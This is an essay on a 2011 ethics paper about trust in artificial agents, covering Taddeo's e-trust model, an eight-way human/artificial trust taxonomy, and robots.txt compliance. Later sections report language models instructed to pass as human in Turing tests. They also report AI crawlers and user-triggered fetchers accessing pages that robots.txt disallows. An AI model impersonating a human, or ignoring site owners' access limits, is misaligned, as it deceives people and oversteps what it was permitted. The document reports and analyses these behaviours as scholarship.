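# "Developing artificial agents worthy of trust": the 2011 paper by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf

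## The paper and the account of e-trust it starts from

"Developing artificial agents worthy of trust" is a computer ethics paper published in March 2011 in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. It is about trust between people and artificial agents (roughly, programs and robots that act with some independence) and trust among such agents. Its subtitle is "Would you buy a used car from this artificial agent?" Its three authors come from computer science. Frances Grodzinsky joined Sacred Heart University in Connecticut in 1985 and taught computer ethics and software engineering there. Keith Miller, according to his own *Professional Experiences* page, was a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois at Springfield from 1993 to 2013. Marty Wolf is a computer scientist at Bemidji State University in Minnesota and was co-chair of the Association for Computing Machinery's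 Committee on Professional Ethics when the association revised its code of ethics in 2018.

In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) complain that research on trust in artificial agents had looked mostly at the agents and the people who encounter them after release, and had neglected the people who design, write and deploy them. This matters in practice because someone can trust a neighbour without being able to explain why, but a developer whose shopping program has to choose a seller must put some rule into code, and the program will then apply that rule to every seller it encounters.

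The journal had asked for papers on e-trust, which is trust in digital settings, by March 2010. The call, which CSR News reprinted, described two camps. One held that trust requires bodily encounters, with their emotional and cultural aspects, and so cannot exist online. The other dropped that requirement and asked what e-trust is like. The issue containing the 2011 paper opened with an editorial, *The case for e-trust* (2011), by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf side with the second camp and build on Taddeo's work in particular.

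Grodzinsky and colleagues define an artificial agent as a nonhuman entity that acts autonomously, interacts with its environment and adapts itself. Web bots and robots both qualify. The adaptation can be as slight as a change in the value of one variable, or as drastic as a self-modifying agent changing its own program after release. The authors concede that something might act as an agent without adapting at all, but they keep the condition because they find adaptable agents far more interesting ethically.

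The trustor is the party who trusts, and the trustee is the party who is trusted. Trust between them is e-trust when they interact through digital media and face-to-face trust when they are physically near each other. A robot that talks to a person in the same room therefore takes part in face-to-face trust, even if it has no face, and the same robot on the telephone takes part in e-trust. Taddeo and Floridi also count trust as e-trust when it involves artificial agents, so their definition would include trust involving the robot in the room.

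### Taddeo's model: a record, a threshold, a delegation

In *Defining Trust and E-Trust* (2009), Taddeo reviewed twenty years of theories to prepare for a new one, which she proposed in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010). There she objected that earlier definitions describe only what the trustor believes. They do not explain why an agent decides to trust or how that trust then affects its behaviour.

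She begins with systems that contain only artificial agents, because their criteria can be inspected. A designer sets either the criteria or the rules by which the agent learns them. People trust for a mix of economic, emotional and habitual reasons that varies with the occasion. Her artificial agents have no feelings, and she assumes that they are fully rational in the sense of rational choice theory. Such an agent can compare any two options, its preferences are never circular, and it picks an option it ranks highest.

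Suppose an agent A wants to delegate a task, such as buying a spare part. For each candidate, A divides the number of past successes on similar tasks by the number of attempts, then compares the ratio with a fixed value, the trustworthiness threshold. If the ratio is higher, the candidate counts as trustworthy for this kind of task, and A can delegate the task without supervising the work.

If the threshold is 0.92, A trusts candidate B, which has succeeded in 47 of 50 purchases (0.94), but not candidate C, which has succeeded in 18 of 20 (0.90). B would lose that trust after two failures in a row (47 of 52, about 0.90), and C would gain it after six successes in a row (24 of 26, just over 0.92). The ratio does not reflect the length of the record, so an agent with one success in one attempt scores 1 and ranks above B, a result few human buyers would accept.

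In Taddeo's account, either the designer fixes the threshold or the agents work it out from the average performance in the system and set it above that average. Either way, its minimum depends on what the trustor could achieve alone. If A would succeed in 88 out of 100 purchases on its own, for the same gain, a threshold below 0.88 would let A hand the task to an agent that does it worse. When the threshold is tied to the average, an agent can fall below it without performing any worse than before, because the others have improved.

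Grodzinsky and colleagues consider the same parameter from the developer's point of view. Developers can set the threshold permanently before release, or they can supply a starting value and let the agent adjust it based on its dealings with others. The paper calls the second case significantly different. In both cases, somebody has to analyse the risks, because the threshold is meant to make the benefits of trusting outweigh the drawbacks.

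In this model, an agent is trustworthy only with respect to a kind of task. Taddeo's example is an agent that reliably collects data about a user's recent purchases but cannot be relied on to protect that user's privacy. It would have a high ratio for collecting and a low one for protecting, so an overall score would be of little use to a trustor who needs the data kept private.

E-trust also requires a record of past performance. Taddeo writes that two agents that know nothing of each other may still do business, as Crusoe and Friday did at first, but they do it without trust. Because agents in large systems often meet only once, it matters that, on her account, the record need not come from dealings between the same two parties. Any earlier performance of the task counts, whoever it was for, and a system can pool the results, as websites do when they collect users' ratings. A newcomer with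 no record still has to earn one from partners who do not yet trust it.

A rival school doubts that a success ratio captures trust at all. Durante's *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (2010) follows the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, for whom trust is more than a prediction from observed frequency. The trustor must also attribute the expected success to something in the trustee, such as competence, willingness or persistence, and must judge separately whether outside conditions are favourable. This distinction matters even if one sets aside whether a program can be willing. B's 47 successes might all date from months when spare parts were plentiful, while C worked through a shortage. The ratio does not separate an agent's ability from its luck, and A would do better to know which explains the record.

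### Trust as a property of a relation

The ratio and the threshold determine whom an agent trusts. Taddeo separately defines e-trust itself, as a second-order property of a first-order relation. Most writers instead treat trust as a relation between two parties, as in "A trusts B", which she regards as a mistake.

Purchasing is a first-order relation between a buyer A, a seller B and some good g, and she writes it P(A, B, g). If A trusts B, it skips the time-consuming enquiries about B that it would otherwise make before paying, and it does not watch over B's part of the work. Trust is then a feature of the purchase, a way in which it takes place, and she writes it T(P(A, B, g)). Trust minimises the effort and commitment A needs to reach its goal.

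Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo give a more everyday example in *The case of on-line trust*. Robert wants to know about the Vietnam War and reads a book by Wanda, a journalist with a reputation for checking sources. The first-order relation between them is communication. Robert has left Wanda to collect the evidence and did not supervise her while she did it. Turilli and colleagues define trust by these two features, delegation and the absence of supervision.

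Taddeo argues, against the usual view, that trust must attach to a particular dealing between two parties. If trust were a relation T(A, B), A would trust B for everything. A buyer who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller to be a good lawyer or astronaut, and nobody trusts like that.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the argument only counts against a two-place relation, "A trusts B". A three-place relation, "A trusts B with task g", is just as specific as her second-order property, and it does not imply that a buyer who trusts the seller with a sale also trusts the seller as an astronaut. Her version does add a way to represent the effects of trust, because it describes how the purchase changes when trust is present. Whether that justifies the more complex logic depends on the purpose of the definition.

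She wants it, among other things, for measurement. The more an agent trusts, the less it spends on doing or supervising the task, and a program's time and energy are quantities that one can count. So she proposes to read the level of e-trust off the spending, with the formula

y = (1 − 2x)³

where x is the share of its resources that the trustor spends, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of e-trust. The term 1 − 2x turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number between 1 and −1, and an odd exponent preserves the sign. Positive values of y stand for trust and negative ones for distrust, with neutrality at zero. She allows other odd exponents, to reflect how friendly the surroundings are. The table gives the results for her exponent and, for comparison, for 5.

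| Share of resources spent (x) | Level of e-trust, exponent 3 | Level of e-trust, exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that spends nothing trusts completely, and one that spends everything it has distrusts completely. The idea that trust saves effort implies these end points, but not the curve between them. Taddeo stipulates the exponent rather than deriving it or fitting it to observations. A straight line, y = 1 − 2x, would have the same end points and the same zero, but would put the level at x = 0.25 at 0.5 instead of 0.125. She says that in friendlier surroundings, where the exponent is higher, the same spending corresponds to a lower level of e-trust. That is true only when x is below one half. Above one half, a higher exponent gives milder distrust.

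Taddeo also offers no function that links the success ratio, which yields a yes or a no, to the formula, which yields a degree. B's 0.94 does not determine how closely A will monitor B. The formula is best read as a proposal for detecting trust and distrust in a running system after the agents have made their choices. Grodzinsky and colleagues adopt the ratio and the threshold but not the formula.

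### The six principles

What they adopt as their working definition is a list of six principles, which they introduce with the words "following Taddeo's analysis". The principles apply to TRUST, in capitals, the paper's name for the general notion of which e-trust and face-to-face trust are kinds. In paraphrase, Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that:

1. Trust is a relation between a trustor and a trustee, and either can be human or artificial.
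2. Trust is a decision by the trustor to delegate to the trustee something that matters for reaching a goal. In a program the "decision" may be no more than an if-then-else statement, which its author wrote on the assumption that the trustee will very probably behave as expected.
3. Trust involves risk. The less the trustor knows about the trustee, the higher the risk and the more trust it takes.
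4. The trustor expects to gain. Where the trustor is a program, the expectation may stand in the source code, or its designer may hold it, or both.
5. The trustee may or may not be aware of the trust. An artificial trustee may be incapable of knowing anything in the usual human sense.
6. Good outcomes encourage the trustor to go on trusting. A designer can write this loop into the program explicitly or leave it implicit, as in a neural network.

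Under the notes about programs, the assumption and the expectation in the second and fourth principles can belong to the person who built the agent. If a shopping agent trusts the wrong seller, for example, a developer assumed that sellers of that sort would deliver. The definition therefore includes the people whom the earlier research left out.

The sixth principle is looser than Taddeo's ratio because it covers only good outcomes, whereas the ratio falls after every failure. If a developer implemented only this principle, the agent's trust could only grow. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf can hardly want that, and they describe the ratio with evident interest about a page later, but their list alone does not rule it out.

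### Where the paper parts from Taddeo

Although these principles follow Taddeo's analysis, they fit rather awkwardly with her 2010 paper, probably in large part because of the order in which the work was done. In the abstract of an earlier conference paper, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf gave the same six principles almost word for word and cited only her 2009 survey. They seem to have written the list before they took up her 2010 model, which the journal article discusses alongside it.

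The first principle calls trust a relation, a classification Taddeo rejects, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf do not say why they keep it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because their second principle ties trust to the delegation of something in particular. Their relation therefore includes the task as well as the two parties, so Taddeo's objection about lawyers and astronauts does not apply to it. A developer would write much the same code under either definition.

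They disagree more deeply about rationality. Taddeo thinks it realistic to assume that artificial agents are fully rational, or at least can be designed to be. Grodzinsky and colleagues answer that nobody can guarantee that a developer has built an agent that behaves rationally, and that the claim is weaker still if the agent can change its own program after release. This is a sound warning to anyone who wants to apply Taddeo's model, though it would be unfair as a criticism of the model itself, since she says openly that it is idealised. The rule "delegate without supervision above 0.92" protects A only if A computes the ratio correctly and B continues to behave as it did when it earned its record. Taddeo writes that high trustworthiness "guarantees" future good behaviour, but a good record can't guarantee this for software that somebody may have altered since.

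The two accounts also differ on missing information. Under the third principle, less information means that more trust is required, whereas Taddeo's agents do not trust where they have no information. If a seller D has no history, buying from D takes a great deal of trust on the 2011 account, while on Taddeo's account A may buy from D but cannot trust it.

The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. Grodzinsky and colleagues mean how much trust a trustor would need in order to go ahead, while Taddeo means how much trust the evidence supports. Both can be true of D at once, and a cautious developer would want to know both. The third principle also accounts for the number of attempts, which the success ratio leaves out. One success in one attempt is much weaker evidence than 47 successes in 50.

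Taddeo's work with other authors comes somewhat closer to this view. Turilli and colleagues draw on a survey by the social psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Masako Kikuchi, who found more trust among Americans than among Japanese. Yamagishi and Kikuchi attribute the difference to the tighter structure of Japanese society, where people can count on unfair conduct being punished. This assurance gives them less need for trust. On this reading, trust is a way of coping with uncertainty. But Turilli and colleagues still base it on an assessment of the other party's reputation, and they do not suggest that an agent should trust blindly.

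Grodzinsky and colleagues also disagree with her about whether the setting matters. Turilli and colleagues maintain that online and offline trust are the same kind of thing and differ only in where they occur. Grodzinsky and colleagues contend that e-trust and face-to-face trust differ in ethically important ways, and that digital media bring their own risks.

Finally, the 2011 paper allows the trustor, the trustee or both to be human, and so arrives at eight kinds of trust where Taddeo had modelled one. Taddeo only sketches how her account extends to people. She imagines two customers who let a bank pay their bills. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen her bills paid on time. The other picked a bank at random because he did not want to think about it. To cover both, Taddeo makes her definition more abstract. The trustor need only *consider* the trustee trustworthy, on whatever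 grounds, and the relation then benefits the trustor in some way that the definition does not specify.

The drawback is that the definition no longer distinguishes careful customers from gullible ones. Taddeo does distinguish human trustors from artificial ones. According to Ess (2020), in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, she finds her rationalistic account useful for machines but recognises that trust among them is more limited than human trust, which involves feeling as well as calculation. Developers face a more immediate difficulty when the trustor is human. An artificial trustor uses the threshold to decide when to delegate, but the model supplies no such rule for a person, who may never have looked at the agent's record. Whether that person's trust is deserved then depends on how the agent was built.

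## The model of trust between humans and artificial agents

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use a technique from object-oriented programming to cover both human and artificial trustors and trustees. A programmer describes a general category once, as a superclass, and derives narrower subclasses from it. Each subclass inherits the attributes of the superclass and adds its own. If "vehicle" has a weight and an owner, its subclass "lorry" automatically has both, and the programmer adds only what is specific to lorries, such as a maximum load.

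In the first of the paper's two models, TRUST is the superclass, and face-to-face trust and e-trust are its subclasses. Grodzinsky and colleagues put what the two share in the superclass, including their six principles. Social norms and references from other people also belong there because they influence whom people trust in a shop as much as on a website. Physical proximity belongs only to face-to-face trust.

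An attribute here is best read as a slot that a particular case may leave empty, because some online dealings have neither norms nor references. The same reading applies to the attributes that the authors add to the superclass near the end of the paper, which include reliability, transparency and testing. Because subclasses inherit these attributes, even a small child's trust in her mother has a slot for testing. Leaving that slot empty causes no problem, but its presence suggests that the authors were thinking mainly of artificial agents when they chose the superclass's attributes.

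The channel determines which subclass a case belongs to. The talking robot falls under face-to-face trust because a person nearby hears its voice with no digital medium in between.

Nearness and a non-digital channel usually go together, but not when two colleagues at neighbouring desks send each other messages. The abstract of the 2010 conference paper by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf settles this case by defining communication as physical only if it requires proximity, as talking, touching and sign language do. A message to the next desk would work just as well from another city, so it doesn't count. A robot that passes what it hears to a program in a distant data centre is harder to classify, because whoever applies the model has to choose which of the two is the trustee. If it is the robot, the trust is face-to-face, but if it is the program, the robot is only part of the medium.

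### Eight subclasses and their contexts

The expanded model specifies who trusts whom, which the first model does not. The authors first set it out in the 2010 conference paper, whose abstract mentions "nine classes", meaning the superclass and eight subclasses. Each subclass specifies whether the trustor is human or artificial, whether the trustee is human or artificial, and whether the contact is physical or electronic, which gives eight combinations. Each has a three-letter name, with H for human, A for artificial, P for physical and E for electronic. In the table, the child, the signing robots and the web bots come from the 2011 paper, and the other examples are illustrations.

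| Subclass | Trustor | Trustee | Contact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHP | Human | Human | Physical | A three-year-old trusts her mother to feed her |
| HHE | Human | Human | Electronic | A collector pays a private seller she knows only by email |
| HAP | Human | Artificial | Physical | A patient takes the pills that a hospital robot brings |
| HAE | Human | Artificial | Electronic | A traveller lets an airline's chatbot rebook a flight |
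| AHP | Artificial | Human | Physical | A warehouse robot releases a crate into a worker's hands |
| AHE | Artificial | Human | Electronic | A shopping agent pays a private seller in advance |
| AAP | Artificial | Artificial | Physical | Two robots deal with each other in sign language |
| AAE | Artificial | Artificial | Electronic | Two web bots deal with each other over the internet |

The order of the first two letters matters because trust has a direction. When the shopping agent pays in advance, it trusts the seller (AHE), and the seller may trust the agent not to cancel the payment (HAE). Grodzinsky and colleagues point out that the traditional idea of trust, HHP, is only one of the model's eight categories, though they acknowledge that it is a huge field in itself.

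After finding the subclass, the analyst moves to the second stage, which is to describe the sociotechnical context, meaning the people, rules and customs around the technology. The analyst does this first for the relationship between the two parties and then for their communication, at whatever length the case requires. The three-year-old shares the subclass HHP with a forty-year-old who trusts her employer to pay her, but the two cases have little else in common. Likewise, a video call and an email are both electronic but are very different ways to get to know somebody. In programming terms, the analyst has moved from a class to an object, a single instance with its details filled in.

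The paper's subtitle suggests a case for applying both stages, with details invented here for illustration. A buyer finds a seven-year-old hatchback for £6,000 on the website of a dealer whose sales agent is a program that answers questions in a chat window and has authority to agree a price. The buyer's trust in the agent is HAE-trust because the trustor is human, the trustee is artificial and the contact is electronic.

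At the second stage, the relationship is unequal. The agent bargains for the dealer and can read the inspection report, which the buyer has never seen. She buys a car once every several years, while the agent sells them all day, though she can read what earlier customers wrote about the dealer. They communicate through typed messages and photographs, so she can save every word as evidence but cannot hear the engine.

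The buyer trusts people as well as the agent. When the agent tells her that the car has never been in an accident, she trusts it to report what the dealer's records contain. She trusts its developer to have built an agent that consults those records and does not invent an answer when they are blank, and she trusts the dealer to keep honest records. Her trust in the developer and the dealer is HHE-trust, as long as she deals with them only online.

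Suppose she later finds crash damage. If the dealer left the crash out of the records, the agent did what she trusted it to do, but the dealer did not. If the records mentioned the crash and the agent denied it, she was wrong to trust the agent and probably its developer. An analyst who gave the whole purchase a single code would miss this difference. The relations still affect one another. Grodzinsky and colleagues describe how trust in the programmers of web bots can carry over to the bots. The developer and the dealer are also likely to be companies, which the letters H and A do not represent well. The 2010 abstract promises an extension to groups.

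The model does not settle whether the buyer should pay. HAE-trust includes both her trust in an honest agent and her trust in one built to deceive her, and the second stage collects relevant facts without weighing them. In the abstract, Grodzinsky and colleagues set themselves the "modest goal" of describing and analysing cases of trust more precisely, and they never promised a rule for deciding such cases.

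A classification is useful only if the class affects what somebody does next. The first two letters are useful in this way, because only an artificial trustor needs a developer to write its rule. The third letter adds less, because the second stage covers the communication anyway, and a video call may have more in common with a meeting than with an email.

### Telling humans from agents

To choose the first two letters, the analyst must know which parties are human. Grodzinsky and colleagues expected this to become difficult. They noted in 2011 that programs could already write emails that seemed to come from a particular person, and they expected programs to soon do the same with some phone calls. They thought robots that could pass for human in person were further off, but they saw no decisive reason why such robots should be impossible.

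Their expectation has come true for typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a humanlike character, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, so they identified the real person less often than they would have by guessing at random. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same instructions. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, and the models also passed in a replication with fifteen-minute conversations.

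Without the instructions, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for the Meta model. How easily a buyer can recognise a sales agent therefore depends a good deal on what its operator has told it to pretend to be. Bergen suggested that the models could seem human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

A later experiment casts doubt on that limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human and then tested it in Finnish. They had predicted that Finnish judges would recognise it as a machine. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell humans from ChatGPT. In 23 rounds, a judge took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and only 2 of those judgements were correct.

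In both experiments, the judges knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine. The buyer in the chat window has no such warning and no second partner for comparison, so she would probably find it harder than they did to recognize a machine.

Speech was harder to imitate, at least for the systems of 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short conversations between 28 people and nine voice systems and collected 2,968 judgements from 397 listeners. The listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but listeners could tell them apart from people by their regular rhythm, weak emphasis and lack of hesitation. The forecast about phone calls had not come true for these nine systems, though newer ones may do better.

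Grodzinsky and colleagues propose that once agents routinely pass a Turing test, humans and agents could adopt a common protocol that treats every partner alike. In the used-car case, the dealer's agent would follow the same steps whether the enquiry came from a person or from a person's shopping program, so nobody would need to establish who was human. They call this elegantly simple but mention two drawbacks. Two programs that recognise each other can do business much faster than the protocol would allow, and people may feel more comfortable if they know what they are dealing with.

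Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf assumed that humans and agents would face much the same uncertainty, but software may now have the advantage. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to judge who had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. The documents averaged about 750 words, and a one-line chat message provides much less evidence. But if the result holds for longer exchanges, a sales agent could often tell a person from a program when the person could not. The common protocol would then require the agent to ignore what it had detected.

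Desai and colleagues also had to distinguish who wrote a text from who had the ideas in it, which gave them four categories instead of two. The expanded model has no letter for a reply that a salesperson thought of and a program put into words.

### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers hold that people cannot trust a machine and can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. On this view, half of the eight subclasses are empty. The philosopher Karen Jones, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. But she requires a trustee to have a will, and her examples of trustees other than people are firms and government bodies, not software. On her view, the buyer could trust the dealer's company but could only rely on its sales program.

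Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turns this view into a test. If A trusts B to do something, A has confidence in B, believes B is competent and is vulnerable to what B does. AI systems can meet these three conditions. But A must also be open to betrayal and think that B acts out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan concludes that AI fails these further conditions and so cannot be trusted.

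Ryan takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter that shows what the last two conditions add. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but if they know his motive, they do not trust him. If he then treated them badly, they might be disappointed but would not be betrayed. By this standard, the TRUST of the 2011 paper is a form of reliance, because a program can delegate to the seller with the best record without considering the seller's motives.

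Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another because the trustee can respond to it. If the buyer tells a human salesman that she is counting on him, she gives him a reason to be careful. Al accepts that animals and institutions could respond in this way but denies that narrow AI systems can. A current artificial sales agent might well change its reply if she typed the same words, so the argument now depends on what counts as a response. Someone who agrees with Al would have to say that the changed reply does not come from concern for her.

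Ryan and Al both write about trust in AI generally. Ryan mainly criticizes the European Commission's expert group on AI, which said in 2019 that AI systems themselves should be trustworthy. Ryan fears that this view takes responsibility away from the people who build and use these systems.

Buechner and Tavani offer one reply in a 2011 paper that Ryan discusses at length. They start from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of default trust. People in a familiar city or hospital expect those around them to behave properly, without singling anybody out and mostly without thinking about it. Buechner and Tavani extend this idea to networks that include software, such as an eBay auction, where buyers count on a mixture of people and programs. Ryan answers that the people and the programs can be considered separately, because users trust the company and its staff but only rely on the website.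 The used-car case partly supports Ryan, since it was possible and useful there to separate the agent from the people behind it. But people have default trust before they make any such separation, and Ryan's answer does not show that they are wrong to begin with that attitude.

Grodzinsky and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by describing behaviour that would look to an outside observer as if it rested on trust, without claiming that a program experiences trust as a person does. They also leave open whether a program can be a moral agent. This works well for artificial trustors, such as the shopping agent that pays in advance. Ryan's objection, however, concerns artificial trustees, and in the buyer's case the trustor is a person who can feel betrayed. Here they come close to agreeing with Ryan, because they treat benevolence and honesty as unimportant in the agent itself, though perhaps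 important in its designer.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as one about which concept of trust it would be best to have. Viehoff argues that either concept would do if everybody used the same one and knew what they meant by it. But people already say that they trust Google Maps or do not trust their robot vacuum cleaner. A narrow concept would make it harder to express distrust of a machine, and a buyer who says "I don't trust this bot" is saying something useful. This is a good reason to keep using the word for machines, though it matters less if "I wouldn't rely on this bot" works just as well as a warning.

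Viehoff also describes a proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel that fits the used-car case. According to Nickel, someone who gives a system discretion over something valuable, and expects it to do its job as it should, genuinely trusts it. The designer is to blame if the system fails. The buyer could then say that she trusted the sales agent without excusing its developer, which answers Ryan's worry about responsibility.

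The critics' objections barely affect the eight-way classification. Anyone convinced by Ryan could rename the four subclasses with artificial trustees as kinds of reliance and keep using the table. The superclass is more vulnerable because it treats a child's trust in her mother and a traveller's use of a chatbot as two kinds of the same thing, which Ryan denies. The 2010 abstract lists "reliance" with "trust" and "e-trust" as terms that writers confuse, but all nine of its classes are classes of trust.

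Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf returned to the subject in "Trust in Artificial Agents" (2020), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, and some of the later debate cites this chapter rather than the 2011 paper. Viehoff mentions its label "TRUST*" in a footnote, where he suggests that accounts with their own label arguably do not conflict with the orthodox view, since they refer to something different.

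Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, is more critical and cites the chapter as an example of work whose notion of trust is undefined or very thin. Koskinen defends the view that scientists, who depend on work they cannot check themselves, need trust in a fuller, moral sense, because a colleague could deceive them or be careless. A scientist may use an instrument without understanding it, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Many AI systems do not meet this condition, because not even their developers can fully follow how they reach their results.

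The same difficulty arises outside science for anyone who would trust a machine's makers instead of the machine. If the buyer asks why the agent priced the car at £6,000, there may be nobody at the dealer or the developer who can fully explain it. She can still trust these people to have tested the agent carefully and to put things right if it misleads her, but not to fully understand why it chose that price.

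## What makes an artificial agent worthy of human trust

The 2011 paper's main example of people trusting artificial agents is robots.txt, a text file that website owners put at the top level of their sites to tell web crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that fetch pages for search engines and other services, and nothing forces them to follow the file. Grodzinsky and colleagues take the existence of millions of these files as evidence that people expected crawlers to follow them anyway.

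### Robots.txt: trust or a request?

Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later set it out as a proposed internet standard. A file consists of groups of rules. Each group starts with the names of the crawlers it applies to, or with an asterisk for every crawler that has no group of its own, and then allows or disallows particular paths. Suppose a car dealer's file disallows /stock/ for all crawlers but allows /stock/vans/. A crawler must not fetch a page about a hatchback in /stock/, because only the disallow rule matches the page's address. It may fetch a page about a van in /stock/vans/, because both rules match and the longer one takes precedence.

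Koster and colleagues warn that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners to protect private pages by other means, such as a login. Anybody can read the file, so an owner who lists a private folder in it reveals that the folder exists.

Grodzinsky and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found robots.txt files on over 38% of websites, and later research that found 2.2 million such files. In the 2007 study, *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt*, Sun, Zhuang and Giles examined 7,593 sites belonging to universities, newspapers, governments and large companies. They found the file on 38.5% of them, up from 35% eleven months earlier. The share ranged from 15% of Asian universities to 46% of newspapers, so it depends a good deal on which sites one samples. Not every file keeps crawlers out, because a site's owner can use one to allow everything.

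Whether these files show trust depends on what the owners stood to lose, because under the paper's second principle, a trustor delegates something that matters. An owner who lists a folder of unpublished exam papers without protecting it with a password has delegated that protection to the crawlers. Another owner may only want to keep duplicate pages out of search results, and may expect half the crawlers to ignore the file. A count of files doesn't distinguish between these owners. The paper's better evidence is that some owners tried to shame people whose crawlers broke the rules, which suggests that they had expected obedience and felt wronged.

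The file has since become more common. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), only 24.2% of top landing pages lack one. The samples differ, but if having a file indicated trust, trust in crawlers would have roughly doubled since 2006, which is hard to believe given how some crawlers now behave. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a "preference signal", which seems right for most of the files.

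### Do AI crawlers obey it?

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested bots' compliance on a busy Duke University website in early 2025. They posted increasingly strict robots.txt files for two weeks each and recorded what share of each bot's behaviour complied with the rule. Average compliance was 62% for a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% for a request to stay within one part of the site and 26% for a complete ban. The table gives their results for six crawlers run by technology companies.

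| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey | 30-second wait | One part of the site | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

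Promises therefore predicted behaviour poorly. Some of the disobedience may have come from impostors, since any program can use a well-known crawler's name. Also, many bots would have waited 30 seconds between pages even if nobody had asked them to.

More recent figures mostly concern programs that fetch a page because a user has asked a chatbot something. OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, its program of this kind, because a person initiated the visit. Website owners can still use the file to manage OpenAI's training and search crawlers. TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring, counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass. Digiday reported TollBit's finding that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 were bypasses. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* gives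 about 15% for Europe in the first half of 2026, but this is a share of the fetching programs, not of their requests, so it does not show an improvement. ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name.

OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. A browser doesn't check robots.txt when somebody opens a page, and the standard was written with search engines in mind. But *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all use a page fetched for one user to answer other users' questions, which a browser does not do, and that only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the study observed no violations, but a fetcher that never reads robots.txt could comply with a ban only by chance.

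Some website owners have stopped relying on requests that crawlers stay away. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports that Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, now blocks AI training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with advertisements. This default applies to domains that joined after 15 September 2026. On Taddeo's account, trust means doing without supervision, so these owners have replaced trust with control.

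### Predictability

The robots.txt example leads Grodzinsky and colleagues to ask which attributes make an agent worthy of trust. Earlier researchers had studied benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability in people. The 2011 paper keeps predictability, treats an agent's competence as reliability, and adds identity and transparency. It leaves benevolence and honesty to the designer.

Predictability matters because trust often rests on past experience, and software can change abruptly. People tend to change gradually, but a program works in discrete steps, so one altered instruction can transform what it does. A self-modifying agent could rewrite itself several times while a person is typing a reply. The person's past experience would then be with a program that no longer exists. Grodzinsky and colleagues worry least about fixed software on a secure computer that the user controls.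 They worry more about an agent that many people use and that its developer can replace without telling its users.

An update can change every copy of a program overnight. People can also change suddenly, but if a bank replaces one clerk, its other clerks carry on as before.

ChatGPT-User is a good example that involves no self-modification. During the complete ban in the Duke experiment, it requested only robots.txt. In tests that Chen and colleagues ran in autumn 2026, it never requested that file. OpenAI had meanwhile removed from its documentation the promise that the agent would comply with robots.txt, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported. The change was public, but site owners had to reread the documentation to discover it.

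### Identity

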